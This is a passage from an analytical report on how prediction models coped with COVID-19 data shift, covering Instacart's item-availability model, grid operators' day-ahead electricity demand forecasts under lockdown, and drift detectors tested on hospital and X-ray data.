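Bloomberg Businessweek put the found rate for May at about 75%, and Vanian reported about 85% on 9 June. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* later quoted Schaaf as saying it was back above 90%.

These figures can't show how much the retraining helped, because other things changed too. Shops restocked and limited how much each customer could buy, and Instacart built a tool to show those limits in its app. It also began labelling items as out of stock and removing them from search results, so customers looking for baking yeast in early April might not have seen any.

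Hiding items raises the found rate even if the model and the shelves stay the same. Suppose customers order 100 items, of which 60 are common and 40 are scarce. Shoppers find 95% of the common items and 20% of the scarce ones, or 57 + 8 = 65 items. If the app hides the scarce items, the found rate rises from 65% to 95%, but customers can no longer order the eight scarce items that shoppers would have found. Instacart calls this the trade-off between selection and found rate. A fairer test of the repair would have compared the scores with the shoppers' marks each week, including for some items the app would normally have hidden.

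### Items that nobody orders

The model learns about an item only when someone orders it. Most items in Instacart's catalogue have very few marks or none, because the catalogue is hundreds of times larger than the number of marks shoppers make in a day. In 2023, the company found that only about 1% of items had a mark from the previous ten hours.

Hiding an item makes this worse. If the app hides flour after several "not found" marks, nobody can order it, so no shopper reports that it is back in stock. The found rate doesn't reflect this error because it counts only ordered items. Patients at Penn who received no prompt posed a similar problem, but their outcomes eventually appeared in the records. Retailers' daily stock data can correct some of these errors, and so can a model that raises an item's score the longer it has been since the last "not found" mark.

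Rao, Prasad and Stanley propose sending shoppers to check items when the system has low confidence in its prediction. This resembles confidence-based routing, but their confidence measure can depend on the age of the data and on whether earlier predictions for the item were right. If shoppers had repeatedly failed to find an item with a score of 0.95, confidence could be low, so the item would be checked even though a confidence band based on the score alone would have missed it.

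### A supplier's bulk orders

There is much less evidence about other companies' inventory predictions. Heaven reported that bulk orders had broken the automated inventory system of a company that supplies sauces and condiments to retailers in India. His source was Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, a consultancy that the supplier had asked for help. Sharma did not name the supplier or give figures, so it is unknown how large the errors were or who first noticed them. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* repeats the story in a summary of Heaven's article, so it is not independent evidence. The anecdote is weak evidence on its own, but it is plausible because a model that has never seen a spike will probably underestimate one.

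### The availability model since 2020

Instacart has since replaced the model with one that doesn't need a single training period for everything. Its engineering post from July 2023 describes three parts:

- The general score estimates how often shoppers usually find an item. It starts with the most local and recent marks, and widens the search until it has a required number of them.
- The trending score uses gradient-boosted trees to estimate how far recent events, over half a day to 30 days, have moved the item away from its usual level.
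- The real-time score starts from the latest observation. If a shopper has just reported an empty shelf, it uses past restocking times to estimate when the item will return.

In the invented example, the toilet paper has 28 marks a week. If the model required 25, it could use the last seven days at that store alone. The slow item has one or two marks a week, so the search would have to include a longer period, similar items or other stores. For the rarest products, it can extend to 180 days of data from the whole country. In a sudden shortage, most of that data would be out of date, and the prediction would depend on the trending score to correct for it.

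Instacart's old system rescored every item every two to four hours. The new one makes hourly and real-time updates only for the 1% of items with very recent marks, and updates the rest daily. This cut computing costs by about 80%.

In an emergency, Instacart can change the score below which it hides an item, without retraining anything. Its engineers can do this for a single category, retailer or region, as they did for baby formula during a shortage. FICO recommended a similar change in 2020, when it told banks to raise their fraud thresholds. In *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, Prescott describes a system that continuously monitors the found rate and customers' behaviour and recommends changes to Instacart's thresholds. Its simplest version uses the average difference between the found rate and the predicted score, which is the calibration check that the 93% and 61% figures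 could not provide. Prescott also says that order quality has returned to its pre-COVID level, but the supporting chart has a rescaled axis, so it shows only the trend.

In 2025, Instacart announced that it would pay some shoppers to film store shelves, one aisle at a time. Software then identifies which products are present and which are missing. Unlike the shoppers' marks, the videos can show that a product is back on the shelf even if nobody has ordered it. Danker wrote that the system would start with selected retailers and expand across the United States and Canada that year.

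## Electricity demand forecasts under lockdown

Grid operators forecast electricity demand for every hour of the next day, and they know within a day or two how wrong each forecast was. In March 2020, their forecasts were suddenly too high in much of Europe and North America because offices and factories had closed, but the forecasts were still based on normal weekday demand.

### How a day-ahead forecast works

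Grids can store very little electricity compared with what people use, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Operators use the day-ahead forecast to decide which power plants should be ready to run. Tomich (2020) explains in *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* that operators may have to scramble to start plants if the forecast is too low, and that if it is too high, they call on plants they don't need, which consumers eventually pay for.

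Electricity demand forecasts usually use the weather forecast, the calendar and recent demand. ISO New England's manager of forecasting explains in *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that to forecast a Monday in March, for example, forecasters there look at earlier Mondays in March with similar weather.

The standard measure of accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

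MAPE = average of |actual demand − forecast| / actual demand × 100%

If the forecast is 60 gigawatts (GW) and demand is 51 GW, the error for that hour is 9/51, or 17.6%. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) ignores whether the forecast was too high or too low. It also rises slightly when demand falls, because the same miss in megawatts is a larger share of demand.

### Weekdays that looked like snow days

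PJM runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Its morning peak moved from 7–8 a.m. to 8–10 a.m., and demand dipped less in the afternoon, according to Bryson (2020), in *Testimony of Mike Bryson, Senior Vice President*. For much of April, daily peaks were 8–10% lower than they would otherwise have been, and in early May they were 12–14% lower. Forecasters in New England compared the new pattern to a snow day, when schools close and people stay at home.

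Lockdown changed the relationship between a forecasting model's inputs and electricity demand. A Tuesday at 10°C no longer implied the same demand as it had in February. Demand also responded differently to weather, because homes react more to temperature than offices and factories do, and homes now used a larger share of the electricity. In California, weekday demand was 2.4% lower on average between late March and late July, but the evening peak hardly fell on warm days (CAISO's *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020)). A forecaster who cut every forecast by a fixed percentage would therefore have underestimated demand in a heatwave.

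### How large the errors were

*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares day-ahead forecasts from California's grid operator and from Germany for randomly selected days in April 2019 and April 2020. Britain's operator, National Grid ESO, reported its average forecast error in megawatts against a monthly target in its *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Monthly Reporting* (2020).

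| | Comparison | Lockdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, April | 1.28% too high (2019) | 5.39% too high |
| Germany, April | 3.51% too low (2019) | 2.49% too high |
| Britain, April | 654 MW (target) | 598 MW |
| Britain, May | 546 MW (target) | 535 MW |

Only California's error clearly grew. The German error changed direction and became smaller by Chen and colleagues' own figures, although they describe both errors as significantly larger. Their comparison also uses only a few random days, which are weak evidence about a whole month. At PJM, where hourly data allow a fuller comparison, the error averaged about 3% in March and early April 2020, and March was the fourth-worst month since the start of 2014.

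The British result is impressive, since the operator called April "unprecedently challenging to forecast". The operator credited its preparations with avoiding some of the large errors seen elsewhere in Europe. However, its monthly figures under the new plan start on 1 April, nine days after lockdown began, so they exclude most of the fortnight when, according to the operator, demand was changing continually.

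### Corrections by hand

Forecasters at ISO New England first estimated what demand would have been without the pandemic, then adjusted that estimate by the gap between actual demand and such estimates over the past days and weeks. For example, if the estimate was 15 GW and recent demand had been 4% below such estimates, they would have predicted about 14.4 GW.

To measure how much of a demand forecast's error came from the lockdown, an operator has to separate out the error caused by the weather forecast. PJM did this by "back-casting", which means rerunning its usual model with the temperatures that actually occurred. CAISO did the same and found that the remaining errors were outside their normal range, so it could attribute the excess to the stay-at-home order.

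New York's grid operator ran a separate "COVID Model" alongside its production model. *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions* (Alonge and Edelson, 2020) compared the two models' errors in late June, when the operator was still tracking how demand responded to weather.

### Updating the model after every observation

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, automated this kind of correction. They work for EDF, the main French electricity provider, whose lead forecasting tool is a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up separate curves, one for each input or small group of inputs:

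demand = constant + f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of year) + … + random error

The researchers fitted 48 such models, one for each half-hour of the day, to French data from 2012 to August 2019. The inputs include demand from the previous day and the previous week, so even a frozen model lowers its forecast somewhat after a day of low demand. But the models had also learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, such as the rise from Sunday to Monday, and those patterns did not hold during lockdown.

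Refitting every curve to a few days of lockdown data would have been unreliable. One of their methods therefore keeps the curves and multiplies each by a coefficient, θ, which a procedure called a Kalman filter adjusts after each observation. With a single coefficient, and f as the frozen model's forecast, it works like this:

1. Forecast demand as θ × f.
2. When actual demand y arrives, calculate the error, y − θf.
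3. Add a fraction of that error to the coefficient: θ_new = θ + [Pf / (Pf² + σ²)] × (y − θf).
4. Reduce P, because the observation has supplied information, then add a small allowance Q for further drift.

P is the uncertainty about θ, expressed as a variance, and σ² is the variance of ordinary random error. The filter corrects a share of each forecast error equal to Pf² / (Pf² + σ²). When P is small, the filter treats most of the error as chance, and as P grows, it treats more of the error as a real change.

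In an invented example, the frozen model forecasts 60 GW every day and θ starts at 1. Random error is typically 0.6 GW, and uncertainty about θ corresponds to 0.3 GW of demand. The filter then corrects 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²), or 20%, of each error, and Q is just large enough to keep that share constant. On the first day of lockdown, demand drops to 51 GW and stays there.

A second version adds a "break", in which someone raises the uncertainty about θ to 6 GW on the eve of lockdown. The filter then corrects 99% of the first error.

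| Day of lockdown | Actual demand | Frozen forecast | Ordinary updating | Updating with a break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 51.1 |
| 3 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 56.8 | 51.0 |
| 5 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 51.0 |

After the first correction, the break version corrects 51% of its last error, then 36%, and the share drifts back towards 20%. This decline matters because real demand varies from day to day, and a filter that always corrected 99% of its last error would adjust to every random change.

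On the real French data, the gains were smaller but still large. These are the average percentage errors:

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAM without updating | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, ordinary updating | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

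In the first month, updating with a break made the error 43% lower than the frozen model's, but it was still about twice the normal level. The break depended on the researchers giving the filter the date of the lockdown. They designed and tested the method afterwards, using recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so a live system would probably have done somewhat worse.

The combination in the last row gives more weight to methods that have recently been accurate. One of its members forecasts every day as if it were a Saturday. In the first month, this method alone had an error of 6.09%, worse than the frozen GAM, because its forecasts were too low. The other methods' forecasts were too high, so including it reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

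None of these methods can correct a forecast until the first day of lockdown is over. Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues also tried transferring the change in Italian demand to the French model. Over the first two days, this version had a root-mean-square error (which penalises large misses more heavily) of 1,984 MW, against 3,005 MW for the ordinary GAM. It became less accurate later because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand. From mid-April, its percentage error was 6.09%, almost twice that of the frozen model.

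### Adding data on where people were

Chen and colleagues tried to supply the missing information by adding new daily indexes from Google and Apple to a neural network's inputs. The indexes used phone data to measure how much people were travelling, shopping and going to work. The researchers then forecast demand in 12 regions for the first half of May 2020. They also trained a version of the network on several regions at once, so that each region's forecast could benefit from the others' data.

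| MAPE | Trained on 2018–2019 | Retrained on recent data | Recent data and mobility | Mobility, regions combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 15.0% | 7.6% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| Boston | 6.6% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| California | 8.5% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| France | 22.7% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Average of all 12 regions | 11.4% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% |

Retraining on about ten weeks of data made the forecast worse in seven of the 12 regions, so Instacart's shorter training window would not suit every model. Adding mobility data to the same ten weeks halved the average error. This is the fairest comparison in the table because only the inputs differ.

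The comparison with the old model is less fair. Chen and colleagues present that model as a stand-in for what operators really used, but this seems doubtful because its error for France was 22.7%, while the frozen GAM averaged 3.1% over a period that includes the same two weeks. Even the best mobility model did worse than that GAM, although the GAM had the advantage of recorded temperatures. Mobility data probably helped a weak model more than they would have helped EDF's. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports smaller gains of 25–40%, or 2 to 4 percentage points, and finds mobility data more useful than electricity prices or case counts.

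### A competition on post-lockdown demand

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that tested forecasting methods under nearly operational conditions. Teams forecast an undisclosed city's hourly demand for 30 days in January and February 2021. Each forecast covered the period 16 to 40 hours ahead, and the organisers released the actual demand only after teams had submitted.

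Only nine of the 20 teams that finished clearly beat a simple benchmark, which copied demand from the most recent complete day of the same type. The top five had errors 20–30% below the benchmark's. All of the leading teams retrained or updated their models with data from recent days, and three of the top four combined many models. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) describes one of these three, the entry that came third.

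The benchmark was hard to beat because copying demand from a recent day automatically picks up a new level of demand. The leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* lists average errors of 10.8 MW for the winners and 14.6 MW for the ninth team, which puts the benchmark's error at roughly 15 MW. In early 2021, the winners' own generalized additive model, trained on data up to January 2020 and never updated, had an error of 22.7 MW, considerably worse than copying the previous week's demand.

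Two of the three researchers behind the French study won the contest. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the newer filter they used, which estimates from the data how fast demand is changing, so nobody has to supply the date of a break. It reduced the GAM's error to 12.7 MW, compared with 14.3 MW for a filter with a break set at March 2020. This is encouraging, but the contest took place ten months after the shock, so it can't show how accurate the new filter would have been in the first week.

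They also kept adjusting their procedure by hand during the contest. On 8 February, for instance, they relied on a single model because it had been their best over the previous week. They later calculated that keeping their first strategy would have reduced their error from 10.84 MW to 10.51 MW. Unlike the operators' corrections in March, which had a known cause, these adjustments mostly followed short runs of good or bad luck.

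### How confident were the forecasts?

Some forecasts include a range as well as a single number. Actual demand should fall within a 95% range 95% of the time, so counting how often it falls outside measures overconfidence directly. The competition scored only single numbers, and neither Obst and colleagues nor de Vilmarest and Goude report such a count, although their filters calculate a variance for every forecast. *Pandemic Aware Day Ahead Demand Forecasting* (2022) produced ranges for German demand and describes them as highly accurate.

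The French errors allow a rough estimate of how often demand would have fallen outside a 95% forecast range. Before lockdown, the GAM's root-mean-square error was 1,085 MW, so a 95% range based on that record would have extended about 2,130 MW either side of the forecast. In the first month of lockdown, the root-mean-square error was 2,961 MW. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, demand would have been outside the range 47% of the time, far more than the intended 5%. If they were instead a constant overestimate plus the usual random error, demand would have been outside it 72% of the time.

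An ordinary Kalman filter would have adapted slowly to the lockdown. In the formulas that Obst and colleagues use, the filter's uncertainty estimate, P, depends on the inputs and fixed settings but not on the size of the error, so even a huge error does not widen the next day's range. In the invented example, the 95% range is about 1.3 GW either side of the forecast, and demand would fall outside it on each of the first nine days. The break version starts with the same wrong forecast of 60 GW, but its range of 48 to 72 GW includes the true value. The newer filter can widen the range without human help because it estimates the variances from the data.

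### Did fast feedback keep the failure short?

Operators detected the change quickly. By 23 March, PJM had reported that peaks on 17–19 March were about 5% lower than its models would typically predict, and that the morning peak came one to two hours late (T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day* (2020)). Outsiders can make similar checks by comparing day-ahead forecasts with the hourly demand collected through a US government form described in the Federal Register (2020).

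Correcting the forecasts took longer, because yesterday's error helps correct tomorrow's forecast only if demand behaves similarly on both days. MISO, which runs the grid from the Gulf Coast to Canada, was "gradually improving" its forecasts by 3 April, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Deepens Insights into Pandemic Impact* (2020). But its forecasting manager told Tomich later that month that he had never seen demand change so continuously from day to day. PJM's errors were no smaller in the first week of April than in March. In France, the worst errors lasted about a month. Part of the later improvement came from demand settling down, since the frozen model's error fell too.

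Unpredictable weather and the pandemic still often made demand harder to forecast throughout August, a spokesperson for Britain's electricity system operator told Current± for its article *The impact of the unprecedented COVID-19 period on forecasting*.

Forecasts made further ahead had slower feedback and were less accurate. On 13 March, National Grid ESO forecast that 35.3 terawatt-hours of electricity would be subject to its balancing charge in April, but the actual volume was 30.2. The charge, which recovers the cost of keeping the grid balanced, was 28% above the month-ahead forecast in April and 61% above it in May. The operator had produced the May forecast in early April, before it knew how lockdown would affect its costs.

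### What it cost

Nobody in these accounts lost power because of a bad forecast. PJM, MISO and California's operator all reported no effect on reliability, and ISO New England pointed out that spring demand is low anyway. Overestimating demand is also safer than underestimating it. MISO's operations planners worried more about the recovery, when models that had adapted to low demand might underestimate demand.

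The financial cost of forecast errors is harder to isolate, because even a perfect day-ahead forecast would not have removed the surplus of generation. Balancing the British grid cost about £283 million in April and May, against a benchmark of £115 million. But National Grid ESO met its day-ahead forecasting targets in both months and attributed the extra cost mainly to low demand, with high winds and two bank holidays adding to the problem in May. It had to pay generators to produce less, including £15–25 million for the first stage of a contract with the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

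In spring 2020, MISO's payments to power stations for running when market prices didn't cover their costs were lower than a year earlier. Potomac Economics, MISO's independent market monitor, reports in its *IMM Quarterly Report Spring 2020* (2020) that day-ahead payments fell by 33% and real-time payments by 54%. The report lists the pandemic's effect on demand among the causes. Larger forecast errors may still have raised these payments, but not by enough to offset the other reductions.

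### Forecasting since 2020

Grid operators still track their forecast errors closely. Britain's operator, now called NESO, included demand forecasting among the measures in its *Monthly Incentives April 2025 Report* (2025). PJM's error for hourly peaks was just 1.17% in November 2025, according to *load forecast error*, a collection of RTO Insider's news coverage. The same collection reports that PJM overestimated demand during a winter storm, with relatively high errors. Storms appear in weather forecasts, but in March 2020 the usual inputs contained no sign of the lockdown until demand had already fallen.

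## Would automatic drift detectors have given earlier warning?

Hospitals that predict deaths weeks or months ahead wait much longer than grid operators to learn how wrong their predictions were. Drift detectors could warn them sooner, because the detectors don't need outcome data. Researchers have since run such detectors on records from 2020 to see when they would have raised an alarm.

### How a two-sample test works

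A two-sample test, such as the permutation test described here, measures how much two groups of cases differ and how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Suppose three patients last year had risk scores of 10, 12 and 15, and three patients this week have scores of 30, 34 and 41. There are 20 ways to divide these six scores into an "old" and a "new" group of three. Only the real division and its mirror image give a gap between the averages as large as the real one, so the p-value, the probability of such a gap by chance, is 2/20, or 10%. With four equally distinct scores in each group, it would be 2/70, or 3%. Detectors need enough cases because, with three patients in each group, even an enormous change can't produce a p-value below the customary 5%.

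The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one input at a time. If 40% of last year's patients were under 50 but only 30% of this month's are, the gap at age 50 is 10 percentage points, and the test uses the largest such gap at any age. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many inputs at once. It gives each pair of cases a similarity between 0 and 1, and then calculates:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

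One type of drift detector adds the average similarity among old cases to the average among new cases, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If nothing has changed, cases resemble the other group as much as their own, so the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.6 within the groups and 0.3 between them, the result is 0.5 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.5. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result.

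### A detector on Toronto's medical wards

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model, a neural network with 91 inputs, predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. Their drift detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs, the combination that had worked best on artificial shifts.

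When the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier patients, the detector found no shift. When they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time, it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling several months of data had probably diluted a short disturbance. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts the same month after nurses complained, so this detector would have given little if any earlier warning than attentive staff.

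The best results came from testing 1,000 hospital encounters at a time. The seven hospitals together admitted about 37 of the study's patients a day. If each patient counts once, collecting 1,000 encounters would take about four weeks across all seven hospitals, or six months at an average one.

Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the detector signalled drift, and report that this worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or not retraining at all. They used the previous 60 days of data, partly to allow for delays in recording outcomes. Retraining therefore needs recorded outcomes, even though the detector doesn't. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper gives an average AUC gain of 0.44 during the pandemic, which would require the unchanged model's AUC to have fallen to 0.56 or below, since AUC can't exceed 1. The researchers also seem to have chosen their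 settings by testing them on the same period, so a hospital in March 2020 could not have known which ones to use.

Such a detector may be more useful for changes that nobody announces. It detected shifts in 2015 and 2018, when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. After these changes, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The detector found no shift when two other hospitals upgraded a heart test.

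### Three detectors on chest X-rays

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested three drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto. The X-rays were also run through a model that detected 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The first detector compared the images, after a neural network had compressed each into 512 numbers. The second compared the model's 14 outputs, and the third combined both. All three used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

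For the pandemic test, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day window with 500 from another, leaving 30 days between them. The combined detector detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Windows this long make some delay unavoidable, because a window that ends in late March still contains many images from before the outbreak. So many patients stayed away during the pandemic that the researchers had to lengthen some windows to reach 500 images.

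Less dramatic changes took far more images to detect. In one experiment, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the new sample with images of men. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 10%, even when they replaced half of the sample. With 4,000 images, about a month's supply in this dataset, it fell below 5% once they replaced 40%. The detector was also less sensitive to older patients. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 triggered it, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Such a detector could be slow to register an influx of older patients. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also finds that detection generally improves with larger samples of satellite images, although one of its tests worked well even on the smallest.

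The model's AUC stayed almost flat throughout the first wave, and Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. This is true, but most operators care more about performance, and a flat AUC might mean that the drift was harmless. The AUC is weak evidence of that here because the labels used to calculate it came from software that extracted the same 14 findings from radiologists' reports. COVID-19 was not one of those findings, so a model could have overlooked the new disease and kept its AUC.

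Kore and colleagues also show how an audit can miss a decline in performance if nobody tracks the inputs. In their example, a hospital checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month because 90% of its patients are men. If 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are false, the audit shows an error rate of 9%. If the patient mix then shifts to 90% women but the hospital keeps the same audit sample, the audit still shows 9%, although by these counts the true rate is about 19%.

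### The clearest early warning

The best evidence of an early signal comes from Southampton General Hospital in England. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) used 82,402 visits between April 2019 and April 2020 to test a model that predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit. The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. The inputs were already changing in the first weeks of March 2020, when the weekly AUC had not yet fallen significantly. Fewer people walked in, the average patient was older, and staff recorded vital signs more often.

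The researchers also tracked SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributes to a prediction. Breathing rate and how patients arrived became more important before and during the lockdown of 23 March, which would have given the hospital a few weeks' notice of the measurable decline. But the importance of breathing rate had also peaked in December 2019, probably because of flu, when the model was still working normally, so treating every such peak as an emergency would have caused a false alarm.

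The model's average precision (its positive predictive value averaged over many thresholds) also moved in the wrong direction, rising during the pandemic because the hospital was admitting a larger share of its visitors. But at a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, the model gave more false alarms among the patients the hospital sent home.

| Study | Cases or period per test | When the signal appeared | Model's AUC |
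| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subasri and colleagues | 14-day windows; 1,000 encounters worked best | April 2020 | Declined in some groups after earlier shifts |
| Kore and colleagues | 500 X-rays from each 30-day period | First wave, with a delay | Almost flat |
| Duckworth and colleagues | One week of visits | March 2020 | 0.856 before, 0.826 during |

### Rare deaths and a reassuring AUC

Two studies of surgical patients at a university hospital in Munich found a larger problem that showed only slightly in the AUC. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, built 269 models to predict death after surgery, using 102,666 cases from 2014 to 2019. They tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and 2,251 from April and May. The average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, but the area under the precision–recall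 curve, which is close to average precision, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in both periods, so a change in the death rate can't explain the drop. Giving recent data more weight, training only on the last six months before the pandemic and rescaling the inputs all failed to prevent the drop.

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, from the same hospital, shows how this can happen. One model's AUC fell from 0.951 to 0.914, and the share of survivors it wrongly flagged rose from 7.3% to 10.6%. If 10 of every 1,000 patients die, the model would raise 105 false alarms instead of 72 while catching 7 or 8 of the deaths. When deaths are this rare, a slightly worse ranking produces many more false alarms. But only 22 patients died in the first wave, so the size of the decline is very uncertain.

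Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests by Kagerbauer and colleagues flagged most of the main inputs in April and May but none from January to March. The January-to-March result is doubtful. The share of patients with no recorded body mass index fell from 32.6% in the training years to 17.3% in early 2020. With so many patients, even a gap of about 2 percentage points should be significant, yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.71. A correct test would probably have raised an alarm in January, when the models were still working well.

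In the earlier Munich study, the researchers also warned against retraining too soon, concluding that retraining on a temporary change can do harm. They added first-wave patients to the training data and tested the new model on the following four months. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.052, compared with 0.150 for the old model. Their conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. First-wave patients made up only 2% of the new training data. The researchers may also have tested the two models on different groups, since 61 patients died in those months but the confidence interval for the new model's sensitivity matches 6 deaths caught out of 13.

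Models at two German hospitals showed no comparable decline. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on data up to 2021. The AUC did not change significantly between years for any of them. Calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at one, but stayed stable for kidney injury. One possible reason is that the researchers identified kidney injury from laboratory values, but sepsis and delirium from billing codes, which depend on coding habits that change over time.

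They report no surge in alerts during the pandemic, but their published alert rates are yearly averages. At one hospital, the sepsis alert rate rose by 12%, from 13.1% in 2019 to 14.7% in 2020. A rate that doubled for six weeks and then returned to normal would have raised the yearly average by about the same amount, so yearly figures can't distinguish a brief surge from a gradual trend. A gradual trend is likelier, because the rate had also risen by 11% the year before, probably because staff were recording more data on each patient.

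### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) that lenders use is a simpler measure. An analyst sorts old and new cases into the same bins and compares the shares. If a bin held a share q of the old cases and holds a share p of the new ones, then:

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The index is zero if no share has changed. By custom, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 indicates moderate change, and a value above 0.25 indicates large change. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) use these cut-offs for hospital data in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*.

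The sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals can serve as a test, with one bin for patients who triggered an alert and another for those who did not. With the rates from Wong and colleagues, 9.0% at baseline and 20.5% in the week of day 21, the index is:

(0.205 − 0.090) × ln(0.205 / 0.090) + (0.795 − 0.910) × ln(0.795 / 0.910) = 0.11

| Week starting on | Alert rate | PSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 7 | 10.6% | 0.003 |
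| Day 14 | 15.2% | 0.04 |
| Day 21 | 20.5% | 0.11 |
| Day 28 | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Day 35 | 23.0% | 0.15 |

The index passes 0.1 two weeks after the control chart crosses its limit, and by about that time Michigan had already paused its alerts. It never reaches 0.25, which would have required the alert rate to triple to about 28%. More bins could only have raised the index, so a version based on the full range of scores might have reacted sooner.

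The cut-offs are the main reason for the delay. The index averaged about 0.0002 in the eight baseline weeks, so even the 0.003 in the week of day 7 was more than ten times normal. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. They add that ordinary significance tests flag trivial differences when samples are very large. A hospital could avoid both problems by setting its limit from its own past values, as a control chart does.

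The same cut-offs can also be too sensitive. Williams and colleagues trained an admission model on visits to an emergency department near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, and followed it through 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The index for patients' presenting complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, including times when the model still worked well. The model's average AUC from 2018 to 2023 was 0.875, slightly higher than in training, but its calibration worsened, and its forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need were off by an average of 7.4 a day. Retraining every six months reduced that error to 4.0. Performance was worst in early 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave, but the index could not have singled out that quarter because it had already been above 0.25 for most of the previous four years.

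### Does a model's own confidence fall?

A model's confidence doesn't always fall when its predictions become unreliable, so it can't be relied on as a simpler alarm. In the invented hospital, the virus patients also score 86%, and the predictions of Penn's cancer model were just as confident for patients with missing tests.

Image and text models have richer inputs, so a shift is more likely to be visible in the inputs. *CALIBER* (2026) cites a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues for the warning that confidence estimates may become unreliable on new kinds of task. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that older image classifiers are overconfident on familiar pictures and become extremely overconfident as the pictures get more distorted. Newer ones tend to be underconfident on familiar pictures and become better calibrated, or slightly overconfident, on distorted ones.

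The newer models' result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can be well calibrated after a shift even if its confidence fell by less than its accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 80%, and after a shift it is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 70%. Its calibration is now perfect, but its accuracy has fallen by 20 points and its confidence by only 10, so an operator watching its confidence would have noticed only half of the decline.

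Changes in training can reduce the problem. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method with lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of image distortion tested. *CALIBER* trains language models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. This lowers their calibration error on two sets of unfamiliar questions, but the paper reports that calibration on such questions is still difficult.

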